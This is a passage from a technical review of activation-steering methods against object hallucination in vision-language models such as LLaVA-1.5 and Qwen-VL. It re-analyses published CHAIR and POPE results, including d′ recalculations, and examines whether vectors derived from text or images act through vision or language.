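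The order in which captions mention objects could produce much of the same trend. A caption that has already mentioned the oven is unlikely to mention it again, so "oven" falls in rank. Invented objects tend to come late in captions, so their words rise in rank as the model gets closer to writing them. Mention order doesn't explain the ranks of objects the caption never mentions, but a rank of 5,000 means little without a comparison group of nouns that are in neither the picture nor the caption. For example, "fork" might rank as high when the picture shows a kitchen without a fork.

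### How VISTA steers

VISTA runs the prompt once with the image tokens and once without them. At each layer, it takes the difference d between the last prompt token's hidden states in the two runs. During generation, it adds λd to the current token's hidden state at every layer, with λ = 0.17 for LLaVA-1.5. It then rescales the result to the original state's norm, so the edit only turns the state towards d.

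VISTA computes d at the last prompt token, just before the model writes its first word, and adds the same d throughout the answer. Apart from the rescaling and the final normalisation, adding λd at the last layer increases each word's score by λ times the difference that the image made to that score at the start of the answer. This is contrastive decoding with the contrast fixed at the first word. Edits at earlier layers can do more, because later layers process them. Fixing the contrast also saves time. VISTA generated 27.5 tokens per second, compared with 17.1 for visual contrastive decoding (VCD) and 35.0 for the unsteered model.

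The second component changes the output scores. According to the logit-lens analysis, content words peak just before the final layer, while the final layer favours function words such as "a" and "this". VISTA therefore mixes 70 percent of the final layer's scores with 30 percent of the average over the five preceding layers. This promotes content words in general, including invented ones. In an ablation that apparently left out the vector, CHAIR-S was 42.8 with five layers and 62.0 with only the second-to-last layer, compared with 46.4 for unsteered LLaVA-1.5 in the main results. This suggests that the mixing contributes little, so most of the improvement must come from the vector.

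### What the 40 percent contains

Li and colleagues report that VISTA reduces hallucination in open descriptions by about 40 percent when it uses both the vector and score mixing. These are their results with greedy decoding on 500 MSCOCO images.

| Model | CHAIR-S, unsteered | CHAIR-S, VISTA | CHAIR-I, unsteered | CHAIR-I, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.4 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 6.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 35.2 | 19.8 | 10.7 | 6.0 |
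| Shikra | 56.8 | 31.4 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 38.0 | 27.4 | 10.7 | 8.1 |

VISTA reduces CHAIR-S by 43 percent and CHAIR-I by 36 percent on average, with reductions ranging from a quarter on InstructBLIP to more than half on LLaVA-1.5. The similar falls in both measures are evidence that VISTA does more than make the model name fewer objects.

The table does not include caption length, but in the four printed LLaVA-1.5 examples, the unsteered captions average 82 words and the steered ones 60. If all 500 captions shrank that much, length would account for about 13 of the 26 points, at the earlier estimate of 0.6 CHAIR-S points per word. Four hand-picked captions are weak evidence, though. Steering also changed the content of one caption, from a "red and yellow train" to a silver and red one with a yellow front, which Li and colleagues mark as recovered detail. The same caption now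 ends by placing the train "in the middle of the scene", a statement that CHAIR cannot count as wrong.

Later figures for VISTA are much less favourable. *Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a CHAIR-S of 44.6 on LLaVA-1.5 with VISTA, against 46.0 unsteered. On AMBER, VISTA halved the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated, from 12.0 to 6.0 percent, but coverage of the objects present fell from 50.3 to 39.9 percent. This looks much more like a model that names fewer objects. A difference in steering strength or prompt might explain the gap between the earlier CHAIR-S of 20.4 and the later 44.6.

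For POPE, where caption length plays no role, Li and colleagues lowered λ from 0.17 to 0.01, reasoning that visual information has no time to fade in a one-word answer. Average accuracy on LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding rose from 84.8 to 86.2 percent. The published accuracy and F1 imply that the model went from saying yes to about 90 percent of present objects to about 87 percent, and from about 21 percent of absent objects to about 15 percent. d′ therefore rose only from 2.12 to 2.18, so nearly all of the gain came from a stricter threshold for answering yes. The calculation is approximate because it uses averages over three question sets. If d mainly carried evidence about what is in the picture, I would expect it to help more on POPE, which asks about exactly that.

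Because the vector is specific to a photograph, one could easily test which part of it matters by steering the description of the kitchen with the vector from a street scene. If hallucination fell just as much, d̄ would be responsible for the reduction and the content of the photograph would be irrelevant. If the caption began to mention cars, r(v) would be carrying visual content, and the vector from the right photograph should reduce hallucination clearly more than the vector from the wrong one.

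### A language prior inside the visual vector

Alvi and colleagues found that the difference between seeing and not seeing an image overlaps with a direction they attribute to the language prior, with a cosine of 0.40 between the two directions. To get their raw visual direction, they took questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered correctly, replayed the same answers with the image masked, and averaged the differences in hidden state at the last answer token. For the language-prior direction, they masked the image throughout and took the average difference between the hidden states of wrong and right answers.

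A two-dimensional example shows what this means. Let the first axis be the language-prior direction, u = (1, 0). A visual direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.40 is then

d = (0.40, 0.92)

Adding d with strength 5 moves the hidden state 4.6 units along the second axis, but also 2 units along the prior. Suppose that each unit along u raises the margin for "Is there a fork?" by 0.3 in any kitchen. The supposedly visual edit then adds 0.6 to the margin whether or not there is a fork. Alvi and colleagues remove this part by projection:

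d − (d · u)u = (0.40, 0.92) − 0.40 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.92)

They then rescale the result to length 1, which gives (0, 1). The same strength now moves the state 5 units along the second axis and none along u. The overlap accounted for 0.40², or 16 percent, of the squared length of the raw vector.

After projection the measured cosine was below 0.02, as expected, because the projection sets it to zero by construction. The evidence that the overlap mattered is the reported improvement in CHAIR with everything else unchanged. The cosine of 0.40 before projection is far above what two random directions would give. But both directions come from the token where the model says "yes" or "no", so they could share a general answering tendency that has little to do with stored knowledge about kitchens. The positive sign is also odd, because if the prior direction runs from right answers to wrong ones, as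 the description suggests, the raw visual vector pointed partly towards the mistakes the model makes without seeing the image.

Projection removes only one direction from the vector, and it apparently left behind a tendency to answer "yes". With the cleaned vector, LLaVA-1.5 affirmed 83.2 percent of present objects on adversarial POPE questions, up from 78.7 percent, but the published accuracy implies that its rate of wrong "yes" answers also rose, from 12.2 to 16.2 percent. The sensitivity d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes present from absent objects, barely changed. It went from 1.96 to 1.95 on adversarial questions, from 2.29 to 2.30 on popular ones, and from 2.65 to 2.64 on random ones. Accuracy improved on all three sets only because the unsteered model said "yes" too rarely.

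This result is less surprising given where the edit is made. Alvi and colleagues compared the last five layers and chose layer 30, which has only one layer after it. The vector is an average, so it is the same for every image, and one layer can do little to make its effect depend on the image. The edit therefore comes close to adjusting each word's score by a fixed amount.

However, the method does not apply this adjustment at every word. It measures the risk of a hidden state as

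R = −cos(h, d)

and adds the vector only when R exceeds a threshold. The basic version sets the threshold at the 80th percentile of the risk among correct answers. The entropy-gated version lowers it whenever the model's predictions at the previous word were spread over many candidates. Since h depends on the photograph, the gate can make the effect depend on the photograph even if the vector cannot.

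To separate timing from quantity, Alvi and colleagues lowered the fixed threshold until it opened as often as the entropy-gated one.

| Gate | Share of words steered | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | 0% | 53.0 | 15.3 |
| Fixed threshold | 21.0% | 32.0 | 14.3 |
| Fixed threshold, matched | 58.2% | 30.5 | 14.0 |
| Entropy-gated | 58.0% | 29.0 | 13.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the vector with the simplest gate, and the timing improves CHAIR-S by a further 1.5 points. The scores are averages over ten samples of 500 images, without confidence intervals. The entropy-gated version's advantage over the basic one grew from 0.5 points at a 64-token limit to 3.0 at 512, which fits the idea that uncertainty matters more as a caption gets longer.

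Mean caption length fell from 96.1 to 87.6 words, which by the earlier slope would account for about 5 of the 24 points. But CHAIR-I fell much less than CHAIR-S, as it did with the fixed threshold, so the captions probably also name fewer objects. Alvi and colleagues acknowledge that future evaluations should also measure how much of the image a caption covers.

### Separate heads for truthfulness and vision

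An attention head is one of several parallel attention computations in a layer. If different heads respond to the image and to the truth of an answer, it might be possible to steer one set without the other. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this division in LLaVA-1.5 using 3,000 questions. For truthfulness, they compared a correct answer with a wrong one for the same image. For visual perception, they compared clean images with noisy ones. The largest differences were mostly in layer 30 for truthfulness and in layer 31 for vision.

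These are neighbouring layers at the end of the network, where the model is choosing its next word, so the division gives little evidence about where visual processing happens. The final method also doesn't depend much on the division. It edits the K heads with the largest differences for each purpose, and the search for the best K went up to 1,024, which is every head in the 7B model.

Another problem is that the visual vector in the final method mixes the difference between clean and noisy photographs with the difference between true and false text, which the truthfulness vector already measures. One input pairs the clean photograph with the sentence "The image depicts" and a list of objects that a detector found in it. The other pairs the noisy photograph with a list of objects that are not there.

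The method is called dynamic because it stores four truthfulness vectors, one for each cluster of questions, and retrieves the one whose questions most resemble the current prompt. The choice depends only on the text, so in the CHAIR test, where every image comes with the same request for a description, every image gets the same vector. Here are the results on LLaVA-1.5.

| Vectors used | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | POPE accuracy (GQA, adversarial) |
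|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 15.2 | 75.1 |
| Visual only | 42.4 | 13.2 | 81.4 |
| Truthfulness only | 34.2 | 11.7 | 81.7 |
| Both | 30.8 | 11.4 | 81.7 |

The truthfulness vector, which is computed by changing the answer while keeping the image fixed, lowers CHAIR-S by 16.8 points, while the visual vector lowers it by 8.6. This supports the view that steering acts mainly through the language backbone, though the visual vector also contains non-visual information, so not all of its 8.6-point reduction can be attributed to vision.

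The POPE scores are weaker evidence for steering than they seem, because Yin and colleagues steered with the temperature at zero, but their unsteered scores match the sampling baseline that Leng and colleagues published for VCD. With greedy decoding, unsteered LLaVA-1.5 scored 80.9 percent on adversarial GQA questions in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, so steering may have added less than one point. In an appendix, the unsteered model scores 605 points on MME with greedy decoding instead of 565, which reduces the headline gain from 94.7 points to 55.

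Questions about position account for 20 of the 55 points on MME, and questions about colour for 25. MME asks two questions about each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and gives extra credit when both answers are right, so a general push towards one answer would not raise the score much. This is some evidence that the vectors help the model read images. The gains on captions are smaller for newer models. CHAIR-S fell from 47.4 to 43.2 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4 to 26.4 on InternVL3.

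### Steering only the words that depend on the image

Zhang, Li and colleagues question whether every word should receive the same edit. They fixed a caption that the model had written and computed, for each word, how much its log-probability changed with the image:

Δ = log p(word | image, preceding words) − log p(word | no image, preceding words)

Most words had a Δ close to zero, and a small share of words accounted for most of the total Δ. In "a kitchen with an oven", the image matters for "oven" and hardly at all for "with an". Zhang and colleagues found that adding a vector at constant strength changed the probability of many words unrelated to any object.

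They also argue that averaging over a whole caption dilutes the vector. If only a share q of the words depends on the image, and the hidden states of those words shift by v* on average, the average shift over all words is qv*. If q is 5 percent, recovering v* requires multiplying by 20, which also amplifies the noise from the other 95 percent of the words. The argument is sound under its assumptions, but it does not apply to VISTA, which takes its difference at a single prompt token.

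The paper's own method, Token-Level Visual-Sensitivity Steering (TLVS), uses Δ only to sort words. Its vector is the average hidden state of the 5 percent of words with the largest |Δ| minus that of the 5 percent with the smallest. Both averages come from runs with the image, so TLVS does not subtract a run without the image from one with it. On LLaVA-1.5, words in the first group have a |Δ| of at least 2.3, which means the image changes their probability at least tenfold. I suspect much of this vector is the difference between content words and function words. TLVS also ignores the sign of Δ, so it counts words that the image made less likely as visually sensitive.

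An optional training stage then adjusts the vector to make human-corrected captions more probable. At run time, TLVS compares the model's predictions with and without the image at every word and sets the steering strength by how much they differ. With the published settings, the strength is about 0.1 when the two predictions agree and can rise to 1.5 when they differ greatly. Running the model twice doubles the time per word. An ablation on AMBER with LLaVA-1.5 adds the stages one by one.

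| Version | Hallucinated share of objects | Coverage | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 12.0 | 50.3 | 36.4 |
| Raw vector, constant strength | 7.4 | 45.4 | 35.9 |
| Trained vector, constant strength | 4.1 | 44.5 | 28.1 |
| Trained vector, variable strength | 3.8 | 51.8 | 19.7 |

Varying the edit's strength restores the coverage lost when the strength was constant. On MSCOCO captions, the full method lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 46.0 to 31.2 and raised recall from 78.9 to 82.2, so the improvement did not come from naming fewer objects. On Qwen2.5-VL, it halved CHAIR-S from 24.0 to 12.0, but recall fell by 2.8 points. On that model, the raw vector lowered AMBER's hallucinated share only from 5.4 to 5.0. It is unclear how much the direction itself contributes, because no version combines variable strength with the raw vector or a random one.

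The variable strength makes the effect depend on the image by construction. Without the photograph, the two runs would match and steering would nearly switch off. But like vector C in the kitchen example, steering may still have the same effect whether or not the kitchen contains a fork.

On average, TLVS steered more strongly at hallucinated objects than at real ones. If hallucinated objects came purely from the language prior, removing the image should barely change the predictions at those points, and the steering there should be weak. The result fits the earlier finding that models often invent objects by misreading something in the picture. It isn't conclusive, because TLVS also limits steering strength where the model is confident, and models are probably less confident about the objects they invent.

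### Vectors from the model's own mistakes

Su, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering Decoding*, had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 images and labelled every word of a sentence as hallucinated if the sentence mentioned an absent object. Their vector is the average hidden state of the other words minus that of the hallucinated ones, so it involves no comparison with a missing image. A linear probe could tell the two kinds of words apart with 82.5 percent accuracy in the middle layers. That figure may overstate how well the probe detects hallucination, since words from one sentence could end up in both the training and the test set, and hallucinated sentences tend to come late, so the probe could partly be detecting position.

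The method runs the model twice with the image in place, steering one run towards the vector and the other away from it, and combines their scores:

(1 + α)z₊ − αz₋

If steering with strength λ changes a score by λg + λ²q, where q is the distortion that grows with strength, this equals

z + (1 + 2α)λg + λ²q

The intended effect grows by a factor of 1 + 2α but the distortion does not grow, which explains why a weak vector can have a large effect without damaging the text. CHAIR-S fell from 51.0 to 40.0, while recall fell only from 82.8 to 82.0.

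Judging by the published accuracy and F1 with greedy decoding, Su and colleagues' method made LLaVA-1.5 say "yes" less often on POPE's MSCOCO questions and Qwen-VL say it more often on the GQA questions. Accuracy improved in both cases. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly said "yes" for about 11 percent of absent objects, down from 21. Qwen-VL's rate of wrong "yes" answers rose from about 1 to 7 percent, while the share of present objects it affirmed rose from about 52 to 75 percent. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well a model distinguishes present from absent objects, rose from about 2.2 to 2.4 for LLaVA-1.5 but fell from about 2.2 to 2.1 for Qwen-VL. Qwen-VL's 8.5-point accuracy gain therefore came from a lower threshold for saying "yes".

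In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, SHARP, a steering method by Wu and colleagues (2025), had a CHAIR-S of 34.8 on LLaVA-1.5. The steered model hallucinated less than the unsteered one, but its recall was 59.7, about 19 points lower, so it also mentioned many fewer real objects.

### Which controls these studies ran

None of the four studies (VISTA, entropy gating, dynamic steering and TLVS) reports a comparison with random vectors of equal size, with a constant added to the yes/no margin, or with the same vector applied to a blank or swapped image. None of them matches caption length either. The table lists the nearest comparisons they do report.

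| Method | Difference behind the vector | Nearest thing to a control |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA | Prompt with the image minus prompt without it | Different strengths, with an F1 score for overall caption quality |
| Entropy gating | Same answer with the image minus with it masked, language prior removed | Fixed gate steering equally many words; caption length reported |
| Dynamic steering | Clean image with true objects minus noisy image with false ones | Each vector alone; reversed vectors |
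| TLVS | Image-sensitive words minus insensitive ones | Constant strength; recall and coverage reported |

The reversed vectors in the study by Yin and colleagues lowered F1 on POPE, which shows that the direction matters. But reversing a vector that only moved the threshold would also lower F1. A random vector and a lowered threshold are feasible controls for activation steering. Zhou's study of damaged buildings included both, though it steered along an emotion rather than a visual difference. For the visual vectors here, the only evidence on thresholds comes from the recalculation of published POPE scores above.

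### Does more attention to the image mean more use of it?

A common explanation for why these methods work is that a model hallucinates because its generated words attend too little to the image tokens, and that raising this attention makes the model use the image more. VTI's textual vector, for example, increased attention to the image tokens.

What a head adds to a word's hidden state is a weighted sum

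a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

where aᵢ is the attention to token i and xᵢ is the information that the head reads from that token. The total attention to the image is the sum of the weights aᵢ over the image tokens, and it leaves out xᵢ entirely. Doubling every weight on the kitchen photograph doubles the contribution of the blank wall along with that of the counter. If the model has misread a spatula as a fork, it doubles the misreading as well.

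Low attention to image tokens is just as ambiguous. Li and colleagues point out that some text tokens collect information and pass it on, so a later word can draw on the image without attending to any image token. They also warn that image tokens deep in the backbone carry knowledge that its layers have added, so attending to them more strongly can bring in the language prior too.

Directly raising attention to image tokens, as the method PAI does, can work in practice. In the evaluation by Li and colleagues, PAI lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 46.4 to 22.8, nearly as far as VISTA did. On MiniGPT-4, CHAIR-S fell from 35.2 to 29.2, but CHAIR-I rose slightly, from 10.7 to 10.9. As Alvi and colleagues note, PAI also adjusts the output scores by contrasting them with those from a text-only run, so these results don't separate the effect of attention from that of the contrast.

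Δ from TLVS is a better measure of how the model uses the image, because it includes every route by which the image affects the prediction. Zhang and colleagues computed it for the unsteered model. Computing it again with steering, on the same fixed caption, and subtracting the unsteered value would give the interaction between steering and image for each word. An edit that improves the use of the image should raise Δ for "oven" and lower it for "fork" if the model had mistakenly seen a fork in the image. A rise in |Δ| for both words would mean only that the image had more influence, including where the model misreads it.

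## Text-derived and image-derived vectors added inside the language model

Several vectors computed by comparing runs with and without an image mostly moved the threshold for answering "yes", so a visual source does not guarantee a visual effect. Similarly, if a vector computed from sentences alone improves a model's answers about pictures, its textual source does not show that the improvement comes through language, because the backbone may use some of the same directions for words and for image features. For example, a vector derived from sentences about red cars could change the colour information at the image tokens.

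### Vectors from twenty sentences

In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) computed vectors in text-only language models and added them to VLMs built on those models. They took vectors from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B for the two sizes of PaliGemma2, and from Llama-3.1-8B for Idefics3.

Gan and colleagues covered four concepts: spatial relations, counting, attributes and entities. For each one, they collected 20 sentences and marked the word that expresses the concept, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table" or "three" in "There are three apples in the basket". Their simplest method, mean shift, takes the average difference between the hidden states of the marked words and those of the other words in the same sentences. The counting vector points from ordinary words towards number words. Because the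 counting vector averages over words like "three" and "five", and the spatial vector over words like "on" and "under", neither is specific to any one number or relation. The team also tried the direction of a linear classifier trained on the same words, and directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents activations using a few active features out of many.

They added each vector at the image tokens, the prompt's text tokens, or both, but never at the tokens the model generates. They chose the layer and strength on 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual questions, and tested on 150 others. The table shows accuracy in percent for mean shift and for the best of 30 prompts written by GPT-4o.

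| Task and model | Unsteered | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 74.0 |
| Relations, PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| Relations, Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 |
| Counting, PaliGemma2-3B | 59.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| Counting, PaliGemma2-10B | 63.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
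| Counting, Idefics3-8B | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |

On spatial relations, adding the vector raised accuracy by an average of 6.0 points at the text tokens and 1.8 at the image tokens. On counting, the average gains were 0.7 points at the text tokens and 1.8 at the image tokens. With 150 test questions, 1.8 points is fewer than three more correct answers, so the table gives little evidence that mean shift works at image tokens.

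Comparing vectors added at the text tokens and at the image tokens also doesn't cleanly separate two routes. In PaliGemma2, the image tokens and the prompt's text tokens attend to each other, so a vector added at the text tokens can affect the image tokens in later layers. Idefics3 is easier to interpret because its tokens can't attend to later ones. If the image comes before the question, a vector added at the text tokens can't change the image tokens, so the 6.7-point gain must come from what the question's tokens take from the image or from how the model turns that into an answer.

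Gan and colleagues then tested five other datasets using the layer and strength from CV-Bench. Mean shift gained 7.6 points on average, compared with 6.0 for the SAE directions, 3.9 for the classifier and 1.0 for the prompt. Some gains are much less convincing than others. For example, on a task that asks which of two boxes fits an object better, PaliGemma2-3B rose from 41.2 to 44.3 percent. That is three more correct answers out of 97, and both scores are below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

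The largest gain was on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, where Idefics3's counting accuracy rose from 59.8 to 94.0 percent. Pushing the model towards one fixed number could not do this, because the correct number changes from scene to scene. The vector may have helped the model use the image, or it may have removed an obstacle to giving an answer the model had already computed. The second explanation is worth considering because the unsteered model scored higher, at 66.5 percent, on the harder Super-CLEVR dataset, so something other than counting ability may have lowered its CLEVR score. For example, if many of its wrong answers were not numbers, a vector pointing towards number words would correct them. Sorting the wrong answers by type would show whether this happened.

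The study did not test a random vector of equal size or run the model with the image removed. Its closest thing to a control was testing each vector on the other tasks. In PaliGemma2-3B, the attribute vector, built from words such as "red" and "beautiful", also improved answers about spatial relations. Gan and colleagues suggest that recognising attributes helps the model find the relevant objects. The result could equally mean that the concept matters little and many vectors of a suitable size would help.

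### Does "red" change the colour or the word?

In another demonstration, which looks more clearly visual, Gan and colleagues showed PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image and added an SAE direction for "red", taken from text-only Gemma-2-9B, at every image token in layer 20. As they increased the strength, the most probable colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. For a purple image, the word changed to pink and then to red.

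This looks like mixing paint, but adding fixed amounts to the scores of colour words would produce the same sequence. Suppose that, for the yellow-orange image, a red vector of strength s gives these invented scores:

- yellow: 4
- orange: 3 + 1.5s
- red: 0 + 2.5s

Yellow leads at first, orange leads from about s = 0.7 to s = 3, and red leads after that. For the purple image, suppose purple starts at 4, pink at 3 and red at 0, with orange far behind. If pink also gains 1.5 per unit of strength, the answer goes from purple to pink to red. Each word's score rises by the same amount in both images. The intermediate colours therefore do not show that the vector changed visual information. A uniformly coloured image also has no second object whose colour should have stayed the same.

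### Pictures of a class against its name

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) compared image-derived and text-derived vectors in the same model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Their main experiment used 50 random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although the appendix describes 200. For each class, they averaged the backbone's hidden states over all image tokens and many photographs. They then subtracted one class's average from the other's and added the difference at every image token of a new photograph.

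The model answered questions about what the image showed, what it was for and where one might find it. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer for coherence and for how far it had moved towards the target class, and human ratings agreed well with both scores. The image-derived vectors moved answers towards the target class. In one example, the model described a live chicken standing on leaves without steering, a roast chicken on a bed of dried leaves or herbs with steering, and a pizza on a wooden table with stronger steering. In another, its description changed from two lions to two people in lion costumes, and then to two people with backpacks.

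The answers combine a concept from the vector with details from the photograph, such as the number of figures. But they do not follow a particular part of the image, because the same vector is added to every image token. The model could have reached some of these combinations through language. For example, steering towards "pizza" made the model describe hay bales on a farm as a picnic, but an outdoor setting and the word "pizza" would have been enough to suggest a picnic.

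Rajaram and colleagues built text-derived vectors for the same classes in two ways. The first was the difference between the output vectors the model uses to score the two class names. The second was the difference between the hidden states the backbone produces when it processes those names. Neither steered better than a random vector.

They attribute this failure to depth. The image-derived vectors had the most effect in early layers, and setting all image tokens to zero after layer 12 hardly reduced the coherence of the answers. Coherence is a weak measure of whether the model still uses the image, since a fluent description of the wrong thing would also score well. But the declining effect of steering also suggests that the model relies less on the image in later layers. Rajaram and colleagues also trained SAEs on images and text together, and human raters found more features with the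 same meaning in both at deeper layers. So image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT may come to resemble text only after the model has mostly stopped using them.

### Why one text vector works and another does not

A third study, *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found that text-derived vectors can steer VLMs when added at image tokens. It computed vectors for six emotions from stories and, separately, from pictures, including photographs of faces, then added them at every image token while three recent VLMs processed new photographs of faces. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image-derived vectors raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by an average of 4.96 (making it about 140 times as probable) and lowered the log-probability of the other five by 1.43. The text-derived vectors had similar effects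 in all three models, whereas random vectors of equal size had almost none.

The three studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Concept | Text behind the vector | Where it was added | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | Relations, counts | Marked words in 20 sentences | Image tokens, text tokens or both | Accuracy |
| Rajaram and colleagues | Object classes | Class name alone | Image tokens | Judged content of answers |
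| Xing and colleagues | Emotions | Many stories per emotion | Image tokens, two-thirds of the way through the backbone | Probability of emotion words |

The choice of token position explains part of the disagreement. Gan and colleagues' vectors improved answers about spatial relations mostly when added at text tokens, and Rajaram and colleagues did not try adding vectors there. At image tokens, their results are fairly close. But token position cannot explain why the emotion vectors worked.

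Some measures require a larger effect from steering than others. Accuracy can rise by a few points if steering changes only the answers that were nearly right, but describing a chicken as a pizza requires overriding clear evidence. This difference does not explain the emotion result either, because steering changed the predicted emotion on 47 percent of the photographs in one dataset.

How each study built its vectors could matter more. The hidden state for a bare class name reflects the particular word as well as its meaning. Xing and colleagues averaged over many stories, subtracted the mean of all six emotions and removed the main directions of variation in neutral material, so their vector should contain less that is unrelated to the emotion.

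The models also differ, which seems the most likely explanation. Gandikota and Bau (2026) found in *Gaze Heads* that Qwen3-VL-8B has attention heads that follow the part of the image the model is describing, mostly in layers 20 to 28 of 36. Xing and colleagues added their vectors at about that depth, so Qwen3-VL would still be taking information from image tokens at a depth where image and text representations overlap. Gandikota and Bau found no comparable set of heads in LLaVA-NeXT. Separating the effect of the model from that of the concept would still require testing the emotion vectors in LLaVA-NeXT and the class names in Qwen3-VL.

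### Marking one object in the image

Applying a vector to a single object is a better test of whether the answer depends on part of the image. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, built a vector that marks an object as relevant to the question. They put the question before the image so that the image tokens could attend to it, and ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

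They gave the model the same picture of coloured shapes with two questions, only one of which was about a given object. They took the difference between the two hidden states at that object's image tokens and averaged it over many pictures. The two runs differ only in their text, but the vector comes from image-token positions. Averaging over many objects should remove most information about any particular colour or shape.

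Suppose a picture shows a green circle with a red circle on its left and a blue triangle on its right, and the question asks what is on the left. Song and colleagues subtracted the vector at the red circle and added it at the blue triangle. The edit succeeded if the model then named the blue triangle. They ran similar tests for counting and yes/no questions. To change a count from one to two, for example, they added the vector at an object that should not be counted.

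Song and colleagues tested these edits on 1,000 examples the model had originally answered correctly. Success ranged from about 60 percent for counting to nearly 100 percent for the other tasks, and random vectors of equal size did consistently worse. At high strengths, random vectors sometimes changed a count from one to zero or "yes" to "no", presumably by destroying information about the object. They therefore kept their own vectors below the strengths at which random ones began to work. Vectors from the synthetic pictures also worked on 100 photographs.

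In the spatial task, the vector does not specify a blue triangle, so the colour and shape in the answer must come from the image tokens where the vector was added. The other two tasks are less conclusive, because a higher count or a "yes" could come from a general signal that something relevant is present. Adding the vector to an empty part of the background would test this.

### Redirecting the model to another part of the image

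Gandikota and Bau also found a vector that comes from a verbal instruction but whose effect depends on the image. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with a random letter on each panel and asked for the letter on a particular panel. Half of the prompts began with an instruction to read the comic in reverse. They averaged the difference in hidden states just before the answer between runs with and without this instruction, then added that average during runs without it.

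Adding the vector at layer 22 made the model give the letter it would have given when counting from the other end. This happened in 90 percent of cases for strips of three panels, 93 percent for four and 97 percent for six. The letters were random, so the vector could not have contained the answer, and the letter that the edit produced depended on the strip.

The vector's content nevertheless seems to be verbal. When Gandikota and Bau applied it while the model narrated a whole strip, the narration often began with an announcement of reverse order, so the vector apparently acts much like the written instruction. Although this edit is in the language backbone and has linguistic content, the independence claim does not hold for it, because it changes which part of the image determines the answer.

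This method does not extend to arbitrary panel orders. Gandikota and Bau built such a vector for each of the 720 orders of six panels, but only the one for full reversal worked well. The model followed the other orders well when the prompt stated them, so it must handle them in some other way.

Their second edit changes attention without adding a vector. They scored each attention head by how much it attended to the panel a question was about, averaged over the six panels. They then forced the 100 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,152, to attend to one chosen panel and ignore the others. When asked about the main event of the strip, the model described the chosen panel in 83.1 percent of 3,000 cases. The same edit to 100 other heads from the later layers succeeded in 14.6 percent, and editing every head produced gibberish.

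The edit specifies only where to look, so this answer depends on that part of the image. Another experiment clearly separates the image's contribution from the language model's habits. Gandikota and Bau switched the chosen panel every 50 tokens during a narration. The model kept numbering its descriptions in the usual order but described whichever panel was chosen at the time.

The edit also worked on ordinary photographs. When the heads were directed to one object's bounding box, the model named that object in 76.5 percent of cases, compared with 25.9 percent when the edit was applied to other heads. Unlike a general increase in attention to the image, the edit selects a region, but it cannot correct a misreading within that region. It was much less effective in LLaVA-1.5-13B, reaching only 39.0 percent on comics. Much of the research on steering against hallucination uses the LLaVA-1.5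 family, so those results may understate how far backbone edits can redirect newer models' use of an image.

### Swapping one object for another

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, changed what an object appears to be. They worked with the image tokens as they enter the backbone, and computed a vector for each colour as the average over tokens showing that colour minus the average over all tokens. If a is the vector for red and b the vector for blue, both scaled to length 1, the edit is

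h′ = h − (h · a)a + (h · a)b

This removes the red component of each image token and adds a blue component of the same size. A red petal token with h · a = 3 loses three units of red and gains three of blue, while a leaf token with h · a = 0.1 barely changes. As with Nullu's projection, the size of the edit depends on what the hidden state already contains.

Savietto and colleagues derived the vectors from synthetic shapes and tested them with 300 colour swaps on 60 photographs. Qwen2.5-VL reported the new colour in 84.7 percent of cases, InternVL2.5 in 88.4 percent and Gemma 3 in 95.7 percent. Directions from trained probes succeeded in only 3.7 percent of cases for Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. A direction that lets a classifier detect a colour is evidently not always one the model uses. This is another reason to be careful about inferring how a vector works from how it was derived.

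The harder test used combinations of colour and shape in pictures with several objects. For example, an edit to turn a red square into a blue triangle had to make the model report the triangle, stop reporting the square and leave its report of a third object unchanged. Average-based vectors met this standard in 78.1 percent of cases for Qwen2.5-VL, 75.3 percent for Gemma 3 and 35.9 percent for InternVL2.5. The caption to these results lists only the first two conditions, so it is not entirely clear how strictly the scoring applied the third.

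Here the new answer names a concept that the vector supplies, so the vector could produce part of the result by making the words "blue triangle" more likely and "red square" less likely, especially if neither change affected the third object's name. The edit acts mainly on tokens that already contain the source object, which favours a visual explanation. Asking the model where the blue triangle is would be a more decisive test. If it gave the red square's original position, the edit would have changed that object and not only the list of objects in the answer.

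The earlier colour swaps by Du and colleagues are stronger evidence on this point because they were confined to a single object's tokens.

### What a vector's source can establish

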